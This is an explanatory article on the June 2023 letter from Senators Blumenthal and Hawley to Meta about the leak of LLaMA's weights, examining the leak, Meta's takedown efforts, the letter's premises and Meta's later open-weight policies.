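# The Blumenthal–Hawley letter to Mark Zuckerberg on the LLaMA leak (June 2023)

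## How LLaMA was released and how its weights spread

On 6 June 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's language model LLaMA. They signed as chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). Meta had offered LLaMA to approved researchers that February, and a week later anyone could download it from a file-sharing network. The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model and what it had done to prevent abuse, and they asked for answers by 15 June.

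A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Its weights, which are billions of numbers, contain what it learned in training. The program that turns those numbers into text is short by comparison. Meta had put LLaMA's program online for everyone, but not the weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use, and can train it further to change its behavior.

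Developers differ in how much control they keep over their models' weights. Under API access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send text and get text back, and the developer can log the traffic, block a customer or correct the model for everyone at once. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models behind an API or a consumer website in early 2023, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A developer that publishes open weights gives up that control, because anyone can download the files. Meta chose a gated release for LLaMA, giving the weights only to applicants it approved. But an approved applicant receives the same files that an open release would have provided, and only the licence and the applicant's good faith then guard against further copying.

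### The model and its licence

LLaMA is a set of four models with 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), described by Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) in *LLaMA*. They objected that earlier research on getting the best model from a fixed training budget ignored the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer, they argued, is cheaper to run at the same quality. So they trained their two smaller models on a trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Earlier work had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. Few outsiders could have paid for that, but many more could afford to run the trained model.

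LLaMA was trained entirely on text from publicly available sources. Two thirds was web pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and another 15% came from C4, a public dataset of cleaned web text. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Publicly available text can still be under copyright. The books came partly from Project Gutenberg, whose texts are in the public domain, and partly from Books3, which was not limited to public-domain works.

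The claim that drew the most attention was that the 13-billion-parameter model beats GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues had GPT-3 scores for seven tests of common-sense reasoning, and the smaller model scored higher on five and lower on two. Some of its leads were small (79.2 against 78.9 on a sentence-completion test), and one was large (78.1 against 60.5 on yes-or-no questions). The 65-billion-parameter model roughly matched the best models that Google and DeepMind had described, but scored a few points lower on a broad test of academic knowledge. LLaMA was a base model that could only continue a text, so it was not on a par with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

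Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, opens by stating that the company is "publicly releasing" the model. Several paragraphs later, it limits the licence to non-commercial research and says that Meta will grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society. Meta gave preventing misuse as one reason for these conditions. In an Instagram post that Fortune (2023) quoted the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was "committed to this open model of research".

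At the time, many people, including the senators, called LLaMA open source. In software, the term normally means that anyone may use, alter and pass on the work for any purpose, including commercial ones. LLaMA's code met that test, since Meta published it under a standard open-source licence, but the weights did not. Apache 2.0 does meet it, and Meta chose that licence in 2026 for a model called Muse Glimmer. Willison (2026) described it as an improvement on the earlier Llama licences. Meta's own wording in February 2023 was more careful than that of its critics or admirers. In the announcement, Meta used the phrase "open science" but never "open source". Touvron and colleagues did call their work "compatible with open-sourcing", but they were referring to the training data.

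### From a download link to a torrent

Applicants for access to LLaMA filled in a form. If Meta approved the request, it emailed the applicant a personal web link to paste into a download script. It is hard to establish how closely Meta checked applicants. The Decoder reported numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta asked few questions, but these are weak evidence.

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Both CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* and Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* give that date. The link led to a torrent, a file that lets people fetch data through BitTorrent, where each person who downloads the data also passes pieces of it on to others, so no central server holds it. Soon somebody filed a pull request, a formal proposal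 to change a project's files, on Meta's LLaMA page at GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It proposed adding the torrent to the official instructions. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* treated this as mockery of the application process. The proposal also helped people find the weights. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, told readers that they could apply to Meta for the weights or get them from the link in "this cheeky pull request".

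The leaked files were genuine. Computing reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a researcher who was able to compare them with the set Meta had distributed, found the two identical. The leaked set's size, 235.2 billion bytes, also fits, since the four models in the paper have 117.4 billion weights in total, or 234.8 billion bytes at two bytes each.

Most of what is known about the following night comes from one participant, Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher. In an interview with *The Verge* that he later posted under his username, shawwn (2023), Presser said he had started downloading the torrent, found it slow and begun looking through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working download link to Meta's servers. Presser concluded that it was the personal link Meta had emailed to the leaker, who had included it in the torrent by accident. The link delivered all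 four models in about twenty minutes, while Presser's estimates for the torrent ranged from six to sixteen hours. He put a script that used the link on GitHub and announced it on Twitter.

Meta closed the link within about two hours. According to an early copy of the *llama-dl* project page (Presser, 2023), the link was dead by 2:43 a.m. US Central time, and by 3:58 a.m. Presser had put a full copy of LLaMA on a Cloudflare storage service and pointed the script there. Dates on the later version of the page place this on 5 March. The choice of host mattered because Cloudflare charged nothing for outgoing data. Most storage companies charge for it by the gigabyte, and a thousand complete downloads of LLaMA would total about 235 terabytes. Presser assumed that thousands of people used the copy, but had no count.

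The time stamps support this account, since Presser wrote them as events unfolded and they agree reasonably well with what he told *The Verge* a day or so later. He also reported that when he opened the files from Meta's link in a BitTorrent program, it immediately began sharing them with others, which it does only if every file matches the torrent. His view of the leaker is more speculative. He thought that the person was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify them by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of links sent. Presser was not a neutral observer, since he wanted individual "hackers" to have the same tools as professionals and had put together Books3, part of the text on which Meta trained LLaMA.

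The largest model was hard to run even for people who had the weights. At two bytes per weight it needs about 130 gigabytes of memory, and Meta's instructions spread it over eight GPUs. Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, told reporters that most people did not own the hardware to run it. Users soon found ways to run the models on less hardware. On the later version of the project page, shawwn quoted a user who had stored each weight in one byte instead of two, which reduced the model to about 65 gigabytes and let it run on a single rented GPU for $1.50 an hour. Willison ran the two smaller models on a laptop. Early users had also complained of poor output, which Presser blamed on the settings in Meta's sample program, especially the lack of a penalty for repetition. After a couple of hours of asking LLaMA questions about *Star Trek*, he thought it was close to GPT-3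 with better settings.

### Meta's response and its limits

Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Meta kept giving LLaMA to approved researchers, and Fortune (2023) reported on 8 March that the company would not abandon its open research practices. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

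Meta tried to have the leaked copies removed. People who took the files from the torrent had not signed a licence, so the company relied on copyright and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets rights holders demand that websites take material down. Within days of the leak, Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, made one such demand public and warned users against uploading the weights.

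The best-documented demand came on 20 March, when a contractor, OpSec Online, wrote to GitHub on behalf of Meta (2023). The contractor listed only the address of Presser's project, but stated that most of its "forks", copies that other users keep under their own accounts, infringed to the same extent. This statement is standard wording from GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*. When a project and its forks number more than a hundred, a claimant who includes this wording can ask GitHub to disable them all without listing each one. GitHub disabled them, and recorded that it had applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, its term for such project folders.

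The early version of Presser's project contained two files, an explanatory page and a short script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Its forks would have held the same two files, apart from any changes their owners made, so the figure of 403 does not count copies of LLaMA. GitHub was removing directions to the weights, which remained on Cloudflare's servers, in the torrent and on the disks of everyone who had finished downloading them.

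GitHub restored even the directions. Its policy lets a user answer a takedown notice with a counter notice, after which the company restores the material unless the claimant goes to court within 10 to 14 days. Presser filed one, arguing that copyright did not cover the material. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a report by Business Insider in early 2024, noted that GitHub had restored the project and that Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. As a result, no judge in this dispute considered whether anyone can own copyright in a model's weights.

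A court order would have changed little by then. Closing Meta's own link worked because Meta ran the server behind it, but a torrent has no such server and keeps working as long as a few people keep their copies online. Anyone with a copy can also upload an identical one. About two years after the leak, the original files of the largest model were still on Hugging Face, in the user nyanko7's repository *LLaMA-65B*. Compressed versions for ordinary computers were still available there in July 2026, on a page called *llama 65b GGUF*, three years after Meta had moved on to Llama 2.

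The senators covered all this in one sentence, saying that the full model "appeared on BitTorrent" within days of the announcement. They did not mention 4chan or the person who broke Meta's terms by posting the link there. They also put "leak" in quotation marks and attributed the word to Meta, although Meta's March statement to the press does not contain it. They doubted the word because, as they argued elsewhere in the letter, Meta should have known the weights would spread.

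## The letter's argument, premise by premise

In their letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged the benefits of open access before criticising Meta. They wrote that many experts "compellingly argue" for it, since a larger community can find and fix a model's flaws. Researchers with the whole model can also run tests that are harder to run on closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Bard, and innovation and competition may suffer if AI expertise stays inside a few companies. The senators objected that Meta had released LLaMA's weights carelessly, but they did not argue that developers should always keep weights private. Their objection rests on five premises about LLaMA's capability, the difficulty of correcting released weights, the model's lack of safeguards, the predictability of its spread, and Meta's failure to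 assess the risk.

### A more capable model in public hands

The senators wrote that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in "its size and sophistication", and that its spread significantly raised the level of AI available to everyone, but they gave no measurements. They were wrong about size, because BLOOM, an earlier open model, had 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the largest LLaMA. Their claim about sophistication was stronger, because LLaMA could compete with the better models of Google and DeepMind. Touvron and colleagues named BLOOM and three other open models or model families, and judged that none of them could.

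Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, disagreed that this made the release dangerous. He told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and not dramatically bigger than GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. He also thought LLaMA was not as good as Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model from a research institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates. Given that Falcon existed, he said, it "wouldn't have made much difference" whether Meta had released LLaMA.

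Parameter counts are a poor guide here, since Meta's main result was that a small model trained for longer could beat a much larger one. Test scores are more useful, but they depend on the scoring method. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports the results of running MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, in three ways. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. The original method takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable. HELM, a Stanford test suite, requires the model to write the right letter. The Harness, a program from EleutherAI, at that time compared the probabilities of the full answers.

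| Model | Original method (%) | HELM (%) | Harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65.2 billion parameters | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA, 32.5 billion parameters | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon, 40 billion parameters | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

GPT-NeoX scored close to chance on two of the three methods, so LLaMA was a large improvement on it regardless of the difference in size. Falcon beat LLaMA only on the Harness, the method Hugging Face was using for its public ranking when TII, Falcon's maker, announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) that the model had taken first place. Hugging Face then switched to a version of the Harness that matches the original method. Falcon came out in late May 2023, three months after LLaMA. Its release weakens the case for treating LLaMA as uniquely dangerous in June, but it is little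 evidence of what the public could have had in March.

Manning was right that LLaMA trailed the leading closed models, and the senators overstated its quality when they called its output "similar to products released by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI". In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), published about two weeks after the letter, GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on a test of conversation and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, scored 7.94. The best LLaMA-based chatbot at the time, Vicuna-33B, scored 7.12, clearly behind GPT-4 but fairly close to GPT-3.5.

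Making such a chatbot was cheap. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Stanford team turned the smallest LLaMA into a model that follows instructions. The team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models expand these into 52,000 examples. Training LLaMA on the examples took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's answer 89 times. This is weak evidence, because there were only five judges and they had built one of the two models, and the team acknowledged that its evaluation was limited. Still, the result supports the senators, since it suggests that people who downloaded LLaMA could turn it into a usable chatbot for a few hundred dollars.

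### Correcting abuse after release

The senators argued that when people abuse a centralised model, which runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can update and control it. Once an open model is released, they wrote, it "will always be available to bad actors". Their main example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI had published. People had used it to make violent and sexual pictures, including pornographic deepfakes (fabricated images of real people).

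Stable Diffusion illustrates the mechanism. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the software came with a safety classifier that checks finished images and removes undesirable ones. The company switched it on by default and noted that its settings could "be readily adjusted". People who run the software on a home computer, rather than through a company's server, control those settings themselves.

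The senators claimed that a developer can respond to abuse more effectively when it still controls the model, and they limited this claim to "this stage of technology's development". They also wrote that people had misused ChatGPT, a closed system, for malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene content involving children. This abuse suggests that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety, but the senators didn't claim that it did. However, they gave no example of OpenAI noticing abuse and stopping it, so they only assumed that a developer's control makes its response more effective.

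The half of the premise about released weights was better supported, because by then Meta had failed to remove LLaMA from the internet.

Two of the footnotes in this passage do not support their sentences. The senators cited a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, for the criminal uses of ChatGPT. According to eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*, that report drew on workshops in which experts tested how ChatGPT responded to potentially criminal requests. Such tests can show what ChatGPT would do for a criminal, but they do not document criminals using it.

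The other error is the senators' claim that pornographic deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". Their footnote cites a Fast Company article, but the 96% in its title is the share of some 15,000 deepfake videos that are porn, not the share that feature women. The count came from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam startup, and CNN (2019) reported it on 7 October of that year. Deeptrace had found 14,678 deepfake videos online; 96% were pornographic, and all of the pornographic ones featured women, which is a stronger finding than the one the senators gave. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022 (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so the figure predates the model by almost three years and describes videos made with other tools.

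### Safeguards and the note from a "son"

The senators wrote that Meta had apparently "done little to restrict the model" from helping with dangerous or criminal requests. They gave the example of a request for a note "pretending to be someone's son" who is in trouble and needs money. They reported that ChatGPT refuses on ethical grounds, while LLaMA writes the note. They said LLaMA would also give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

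The senators cited no source for any of this and did not say which of the four LLaMA models had produced the note, what settings it used, or whether someone had first turned it into a chatbot. The result is still believable, since Touvron and colleagues found that the largest LLaMA could follow basic instructions without further training.

The senators' comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT is flawed because only ChatGPT had been trained to decline requests. LLaMA is a base model, which only continues text. Given the senators' request, it predicts what would plausibly come next, which might be the note, a second request of the same kind, a reply from someone on a web forum, or a refusal. ChatGPT began as a model of this sort, and OpenAI then trained it further, using people's ratings of its answers, to do what users ask and decline certain requests. The senators' test therefore detected whether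 a model had been through safety training, the part of this process that teaches it to decline. It could not show that Meta had built safeguards badly, because Meta had not tried to build any. Meta disclosed this in its *LLaMA Model Card*, warning that the model "has not been trained with human feedback" and could therefore produce toxic or false text.

This answers the suggestion that LLaMA was unusually compliant for its type, but the senators could reply that a swindler does not care about types of model, and that Meta chose to release the version without any refusals. That reply is fair, but safety training would have helped less than they implied, because people who have a model's weights can undo it by training the model further. The example is also mild. The fraud happens when someone sends the note to a parent who is not theirs. Without the word "pretending", the request is for an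 ordinary family letter, which a chatbot has little reason to refuse.

The senators gave two examples of how people had used LLaMA. In one, they wrote, people had used it to "automate conversations on Tinder", the dating app. But their source, Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook's Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, describes a LLaMA chatbot that only suggested messages, which users had to paste into Tinder by hand. Alfredo Ortega, the security engineer who built it, thought someone would eventually automate the process. GPT-4 also wrote Tinder profiles when Vice asked it to, and wrote them better, so missing safeguards had little to do with this use of LLaMA. Another Vice article about Ortega's bot, *People Used Facebook's Leaked AI to Create a 'Based' Chatbot*, would have supported the senators' argument better, because it reported that users were asking the bot to rank people's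 ethnicities.

Their other case was Alpaca, which the senators wrote that Stanford had taken down "over providing incorrect information and troubling responses". They left out rising costs, a reason given in the title of the article they cited, Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to 'Hallucinations' and Rising Costs*. Taori and colleagues gave hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters" as their reasons, and added that the demo had mostly served its purpose. The inadequate filters do support the senators' case. But the team closed only a public website, on 21 March according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The code and training data stayed online, and anyone with LLaMA's weights could use them to rebuild the model. Alpaca therefore illustrated the senators' argument about correction better than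 the one about safeguards, because Stanford could shut down only the copy on its own server.

### Whether Meta could have foreseen the spread

The senators wrote that LLaMA was "regrettably, but predictably" on BitTorrent within days. They inferred from the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release that Meta should have known this would happen. They also mentioned, without a source, that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. That remark suggests a possible motive, but it has no bearing on what Meta expected to happen to a model whose licence ruled out commercial use.

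In Meta's defense, the company did restrict access, and the weights became public because somebody broke its terms, though one dishonest or careless applicant was enough to defeat the restriction. The senators were inconsistent on this point. They acknowledged that Meta had released LLaMA to "approved researchers" but later called the release "unrestrained and permissive".

The senators also missed a recent precedent involving Stable Diffusion, even though they discussed that model. Stability AI first gave its weights only to researchers who obtained access, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The model reportedly leaked on 4chan before its public release, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which is dated 17 August 2022 and relies on a single news report. Stability AI was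 about to publish the weights anyway, so it lost only a few days of control over them. But the model had apparently gone from a researchers-only release to the same message board as LLaMA, six months earlier. This premise is the strongest of the five, though the senators gave the least evidence for it.

### Risk assessment and ethics

The senators' most serious charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" and had not even considered the ethics of the release. They based this on LLaMA's model card and research paper, which they said gave few details of testing apart from "technical measurements of bias".

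Taken literally, the claim about ethics is hard to reconcile with the model card, which has a section headed "Ethical considerations". In that section, Meta AI warned that the training data contained offensive and biased material, that the model would probably state falsehoods, and that nobody should use it to inform decisions "central to human life". It listed misinformation and harmful content among the "fraught use cases" and told developers not to build products on LLaMA without further work on the risks. The section on mitigations describes only one measure, a filter that kept web pages resembling Wikipedia or its references. Touvron and colleagues presented much the same filtering in their paper as a way to remove low-quality text.

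Touvron and colleagues tested the models for toxicity as well as bias. They had the models complete about 100,000 openings of text, and an automatic service rated each result from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). When they added an instruction to be polite and respectful, the largest LLaMA's average score rose from 0.128 to 0.141, while the smallest model's fell from 0.106 to 0.081.

Meta's researchers measured stereotypes with pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and counted how often the model rated the stereotyped one more likely. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. LLaMA did so 66.6% of the time, slightly less than GPT-3's 67.2%, but its rate on religion was 79%. Another test checked whether the model could tell whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour." For "his", "him" and "he", the largest LLaMA was right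 72.1% of the time, but only 63.3% when the pronoun went against the usual gender of the occupation. The last test used questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest model answered 57% truthfully, about twice GPT-3's share, but the researchers still considered this low.

All of these tests concern what LLaMA does when nobody is trying to abuse it. The truthfulness test, for example, measures whether the model repeats medical myths, but none of the tests measures whether it will write a convincing phishing email on request. Meta did not estimate in the paper or the model card how much LLaMA would help a fraudster or a malware author, or discuss what would happen if the weights reached people it had not approved. The researchers did calculate the carbon emissions from developing the models (about 1,015 tonnes), and they admitted that their tests were "not sufficient to fully understand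 the risks".

So the senators were wrong that Meta had ignored ethics, but right that it had published nothing about the ethics of releasing the weights. We can't tell from two public documents whether Meta had assessed that risk privately, and the senators were careful to write "appears". They were less careful in calling Meta's documentation sparse next to OpenAI's for ChatGPT and GPT-4, since the footnote to that sentence lists only the two LLaMA documents.

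### Spam, rules on use and marginal risk

Even if all five premises were true, it would not follow that the release did much harm, and the senators' critics concentrated on this gap. Vipul Ved Prakash, chief executive of the AI company Together, addressed spam, the first danger on the senators' list. He told VentureBeat that using a language model for spam "makes no sense" because spammers have much cheaper ways to produce messages. Prakash had helped create a widely used anti-spam system, but he also had a stake in the outcome, since Together was rebuilding LLaMA's training dataset to make its own open models.

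Prakash's argument works for bulk advertising, where one text goes to millions of people. It is weaker for the note from the "son". That kind of fraud works better when the message fits the victim and someone answers the victim's replies, and a language model could make that labor cheaper. Prakash also compared language models to programming languages, which criminals use but no society restricts for that reason. The comparison assumes that the benefits outweigh the harms for both, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

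Manning instead proposed regulating "uses of technology rather than the availability of the technology". He urged the government and AI researchers to develop rules for everyone who builds or uses large models, but worried that limits on availability would also shut out students and small companies who would do no harm. Rules on use are hard to enforce, however. A law against fraud applies whether or not the fraudster used LLaMA, but the authorities have to find the fraudster first, and the developer has no log of what a model does on a private computer.

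Both men were in effect asking about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. The senators mostly counted misuse without making this comparison. LLaMA added almost no risk in their Tinder example, since GPT-4 did the same job better. It added a little in the example of the son's note, since most swindlers can write a short letter but might want help writing hundreds of them or writing in a foreign language.

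Manning excused LLaMA partly because Falcon was available, but Falcon's developers could have used LLaMA to excuse Falcon in the same way. If each developer uses only the latest rival model as its baseline, every release looks harmless, even when a year of releases has changed what a criminal can do at home.

Better evidence has since appeared for the senators' strongest example, deepfakes. *Deepfakes on Demand*, published in 2025, counted almost 35,000 downloadable image-model variants that people had made for creating deepfakes. Most were variants of Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer model. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of the variants targeted women. The senators had given the same percentage for Stable Diffusion without support, but the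 match is a coincidence.

Deepfake pornography existed before anyone could download such models. In 2019 Deeptrace found sellers offering custom videos for as little as $3, and one seller asked for 250 photos of the victim and two days to make the video. Someone who downloads a finished variant needs neither a seller nor photos, and can make as many pictures as they like. A company that ran the only copy of an image model could also delete an abusive variant for everyone, which no one can do once people have saved it. The count covers models and downloads, not pictures or victims, so the size of the added harm remains uncertain. It is also limited to image models. A fake nude harms the person it depicts as soon as it circulates, while most of the text the senators feared from LLaMA does harm only if somebody believes it.

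## The nine questions and what Meta has disclosed

Blumenthal and Hawley gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions, but Meta had no legal duty to reply. Senate committees and subcommittees can issue subpoenas, which order people or companies to testify or hand over documents. The letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law was only a request. The senators wrote that they "respectfully write to ask" for answers by 15 June 2023, and they named no penalty for not replying. Senator Hawley's office used stronger language in the title of its press release, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

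Such a letter can still put pressure on a company. The senators mentioned that Congress was considering AI legislation and that Meta was already bound by a consent decree (a settlement) with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, told VentureBeat that no one was announcing regulation, but that a letter like this one carried an implied "or else."

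The senators first asked, in their longest question, whether Meta had assessed the risk of LLaMA reaching people it had not approved, how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and whom it had consulted. The second question was about Meta's actions since the leak, and the third about safeguards added in training. The senators asked in the fourth and fifth whether Meta had changed its practices, and whether it had considered alternatives such as an API or a sandbox (a restricted environment that Meta would run). The sixth and seventh were about rules for withholding models and about public documentation like OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. The last two were about Meta's use of its users' data.

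These questions are stronger than the argument that precedes them. Most concern facts that only Meta had, and the answers would have been useful even to someone who thought the release was harmless.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. He also told the podcaster Lex Fridman that week that LLaMA or the model underlying it would be "the engine that powers" AI agents for small businesses and creators on Meta's apps. A week later VentureBeat, citing The Information, reported that Meta was working to make LLaMA's successor available for commercial use. Meta has no known published reply to the senators, though it may have answered them privately. Public information on the nine questions comes from documents Meta published for other reasons and from a lawsuit.

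### Vetting and the response to the leak

When Meta launched Llama 2 in July 2023, it reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA model, but it has not said how many people received it. Its published criteria for granting access were only broad categories of applicant.

The missing number of approved applicants matters for the senators' claim that the leak was predictable. If each approved applicant had a one-in-10,000 chance of posting the weights, the chance of a leak would be about 1% with 100 recipients and about 63% with 10,000. The true chance per person is unknown, but at that rate a leak would have been likely even if Meta had approved only a tenth of the requests.

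Meta's later documents describe how the company assesses newer models, but they do not show whether anyone at Meta estimated the risk of a leak in early 2023 or whether the company identified the leaker afterwards.

On the second question, the takedown notices are public, mainly because the websites that received them disclosed them. The senators also asked whether Meta had tracked the use of LLaMA in fraud and spam aimed at users of its platforms. Meta could see a scammer's Facebook or Instagram accounts, but linking a scam message to a particular model would have been difficult. No findings from any such tracking are publicly known.

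### Safeguards in training

Meta had already answered the third question for LLaMA in the model card, where it disclosed that it had released a base model without safety training. Meta did far more for Llama 2, which it released on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter. It published a base model and a chat model in each of three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters).

The paper that accompanied Llama 2 describes three stages of safety training for the chat models. First, people wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, together with safe answers for the model to imitate. Meta then trained a separate model to score answers for safety and used the scores to adjust the chat model. Finally, the researchers took hostile prompts, added an instruction to be safe and responsible, and collected the model's answers. They trained the model on those answers with the instruction removed, so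 that it would behave as if the instruction were always there.

Meta also had more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, try to make the model misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, cited the figure of 350 in defence of the release. The headcount is a poor measure of how hard the testers tried or what they found. The paper gives a more useful figure for the smallest model. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, the rate at which a tester found prompts that produced a violation fell from 1.8 an hour to 0.45, or about one every two hours.

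The training greatly changed ordinary behavior. On a test that uses prompts about minority groups, the largest base model produced toxic text about 25% of the time, while the largest chat model almost never did. But Meta published the weights of both, so anyone who wanted a model without refusals could download the base version.

Meta says it trained Llama 2 from January to July 2023, so the project was under way before LLaMA leaked, and the letter should not be credited with this work.

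### From a gated release to a mixed policy

The fourth question was whether the leak had changed Meta's plans for sharing models. With Llama 2, Meta dropped the restriction to researchers. People still had to accept a licence, but it allowed commercial use. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta moved away from the tighter control the senators seemed to want. It has not said publicly what lesson, if any, it took from the leak.

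By July 2025, Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Llama 4, released in April 2025, was the last new generation of Llama, and according to Fortune (2026) it was widely considered a dud. When Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it kept the weights private.

Meta returned to open weights that August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a computer with a single consumer GPU (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). In October it published Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), which has 816 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as the largest LLaMA, but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. It can run on two Apple desktop computers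 with about a terabyte of memory between them. Unlike Muse Glimmer, it comes under Meta's own licence, which lets many developers use it for free and sets some commercial terms.

Meta does not publish everything. It kept a promise to release a version of Muse Spark 1.2 by releasing Muse Spark Open, but by then it already had a more capable model. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 September in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3 without deciding whether to publish its weights.

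The fifth question asked when Meta thinks it necessary to give people full access to a model. Zuckerberg's main answer in 2026 was the political argument, made in *The Future is for Everyone*, that safety depends on a balance of power and that keeping AI in a few hands is itself dangerous. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quoted him calling open models a "positive and important force" against centralization. The senators had conceded part of this argument in their letter.

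Zuckerberg also wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones, and asked the US government to remove obstacles to that. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that Meta may also have had a commercial motive, to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, the company added that open weights help safety research across the field, a reason close to the one it had given for LLaMA.

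These are all reasons to publish weights in general. They cannot explain why Meta would publish version 1.2 but hesitate over 1.3, because a stronger open model would spread power more widely and compete better with Chinese developers. Commercial caution or safety concerns could explain the hesitation, but Meta has not said which.

Meta now also sells access to its models through an API, one of the alternatives the senators had suggested. It is not publicly known whether Meta considered an API for LLaMA. The senators valued the control over abuse that such access allows, but that control may shrink. According to Axios, Zuckerberg wants personal AI agents to have a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people do.

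### Rules for withholding models

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes but delayed releasing the 34-billion-parameter model because the researchers had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. This was an early sign of restraint, but it applied to only one model, and Meta published no general rule alongside it.

Meta published its first general rules, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, twenty months after the letter. Here too the senators probably deserve little credit, because Meta and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta replaced the framework with a more detailed policy on 8 April 2026, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

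Under this second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company first tests a model without its safeguards and assigns it one of three risk levels:

- A model is "moderate or lower" if it could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes that Meta has defined. Meta may release it.
- It is "high" if its release could substantially contribute to one. Meta may release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.
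- It is "critical" if developing it further could already contribute to a catastrophe, or if its release would uniquely enable one and no safeguard could prevent that. Meta then restricts even its development.

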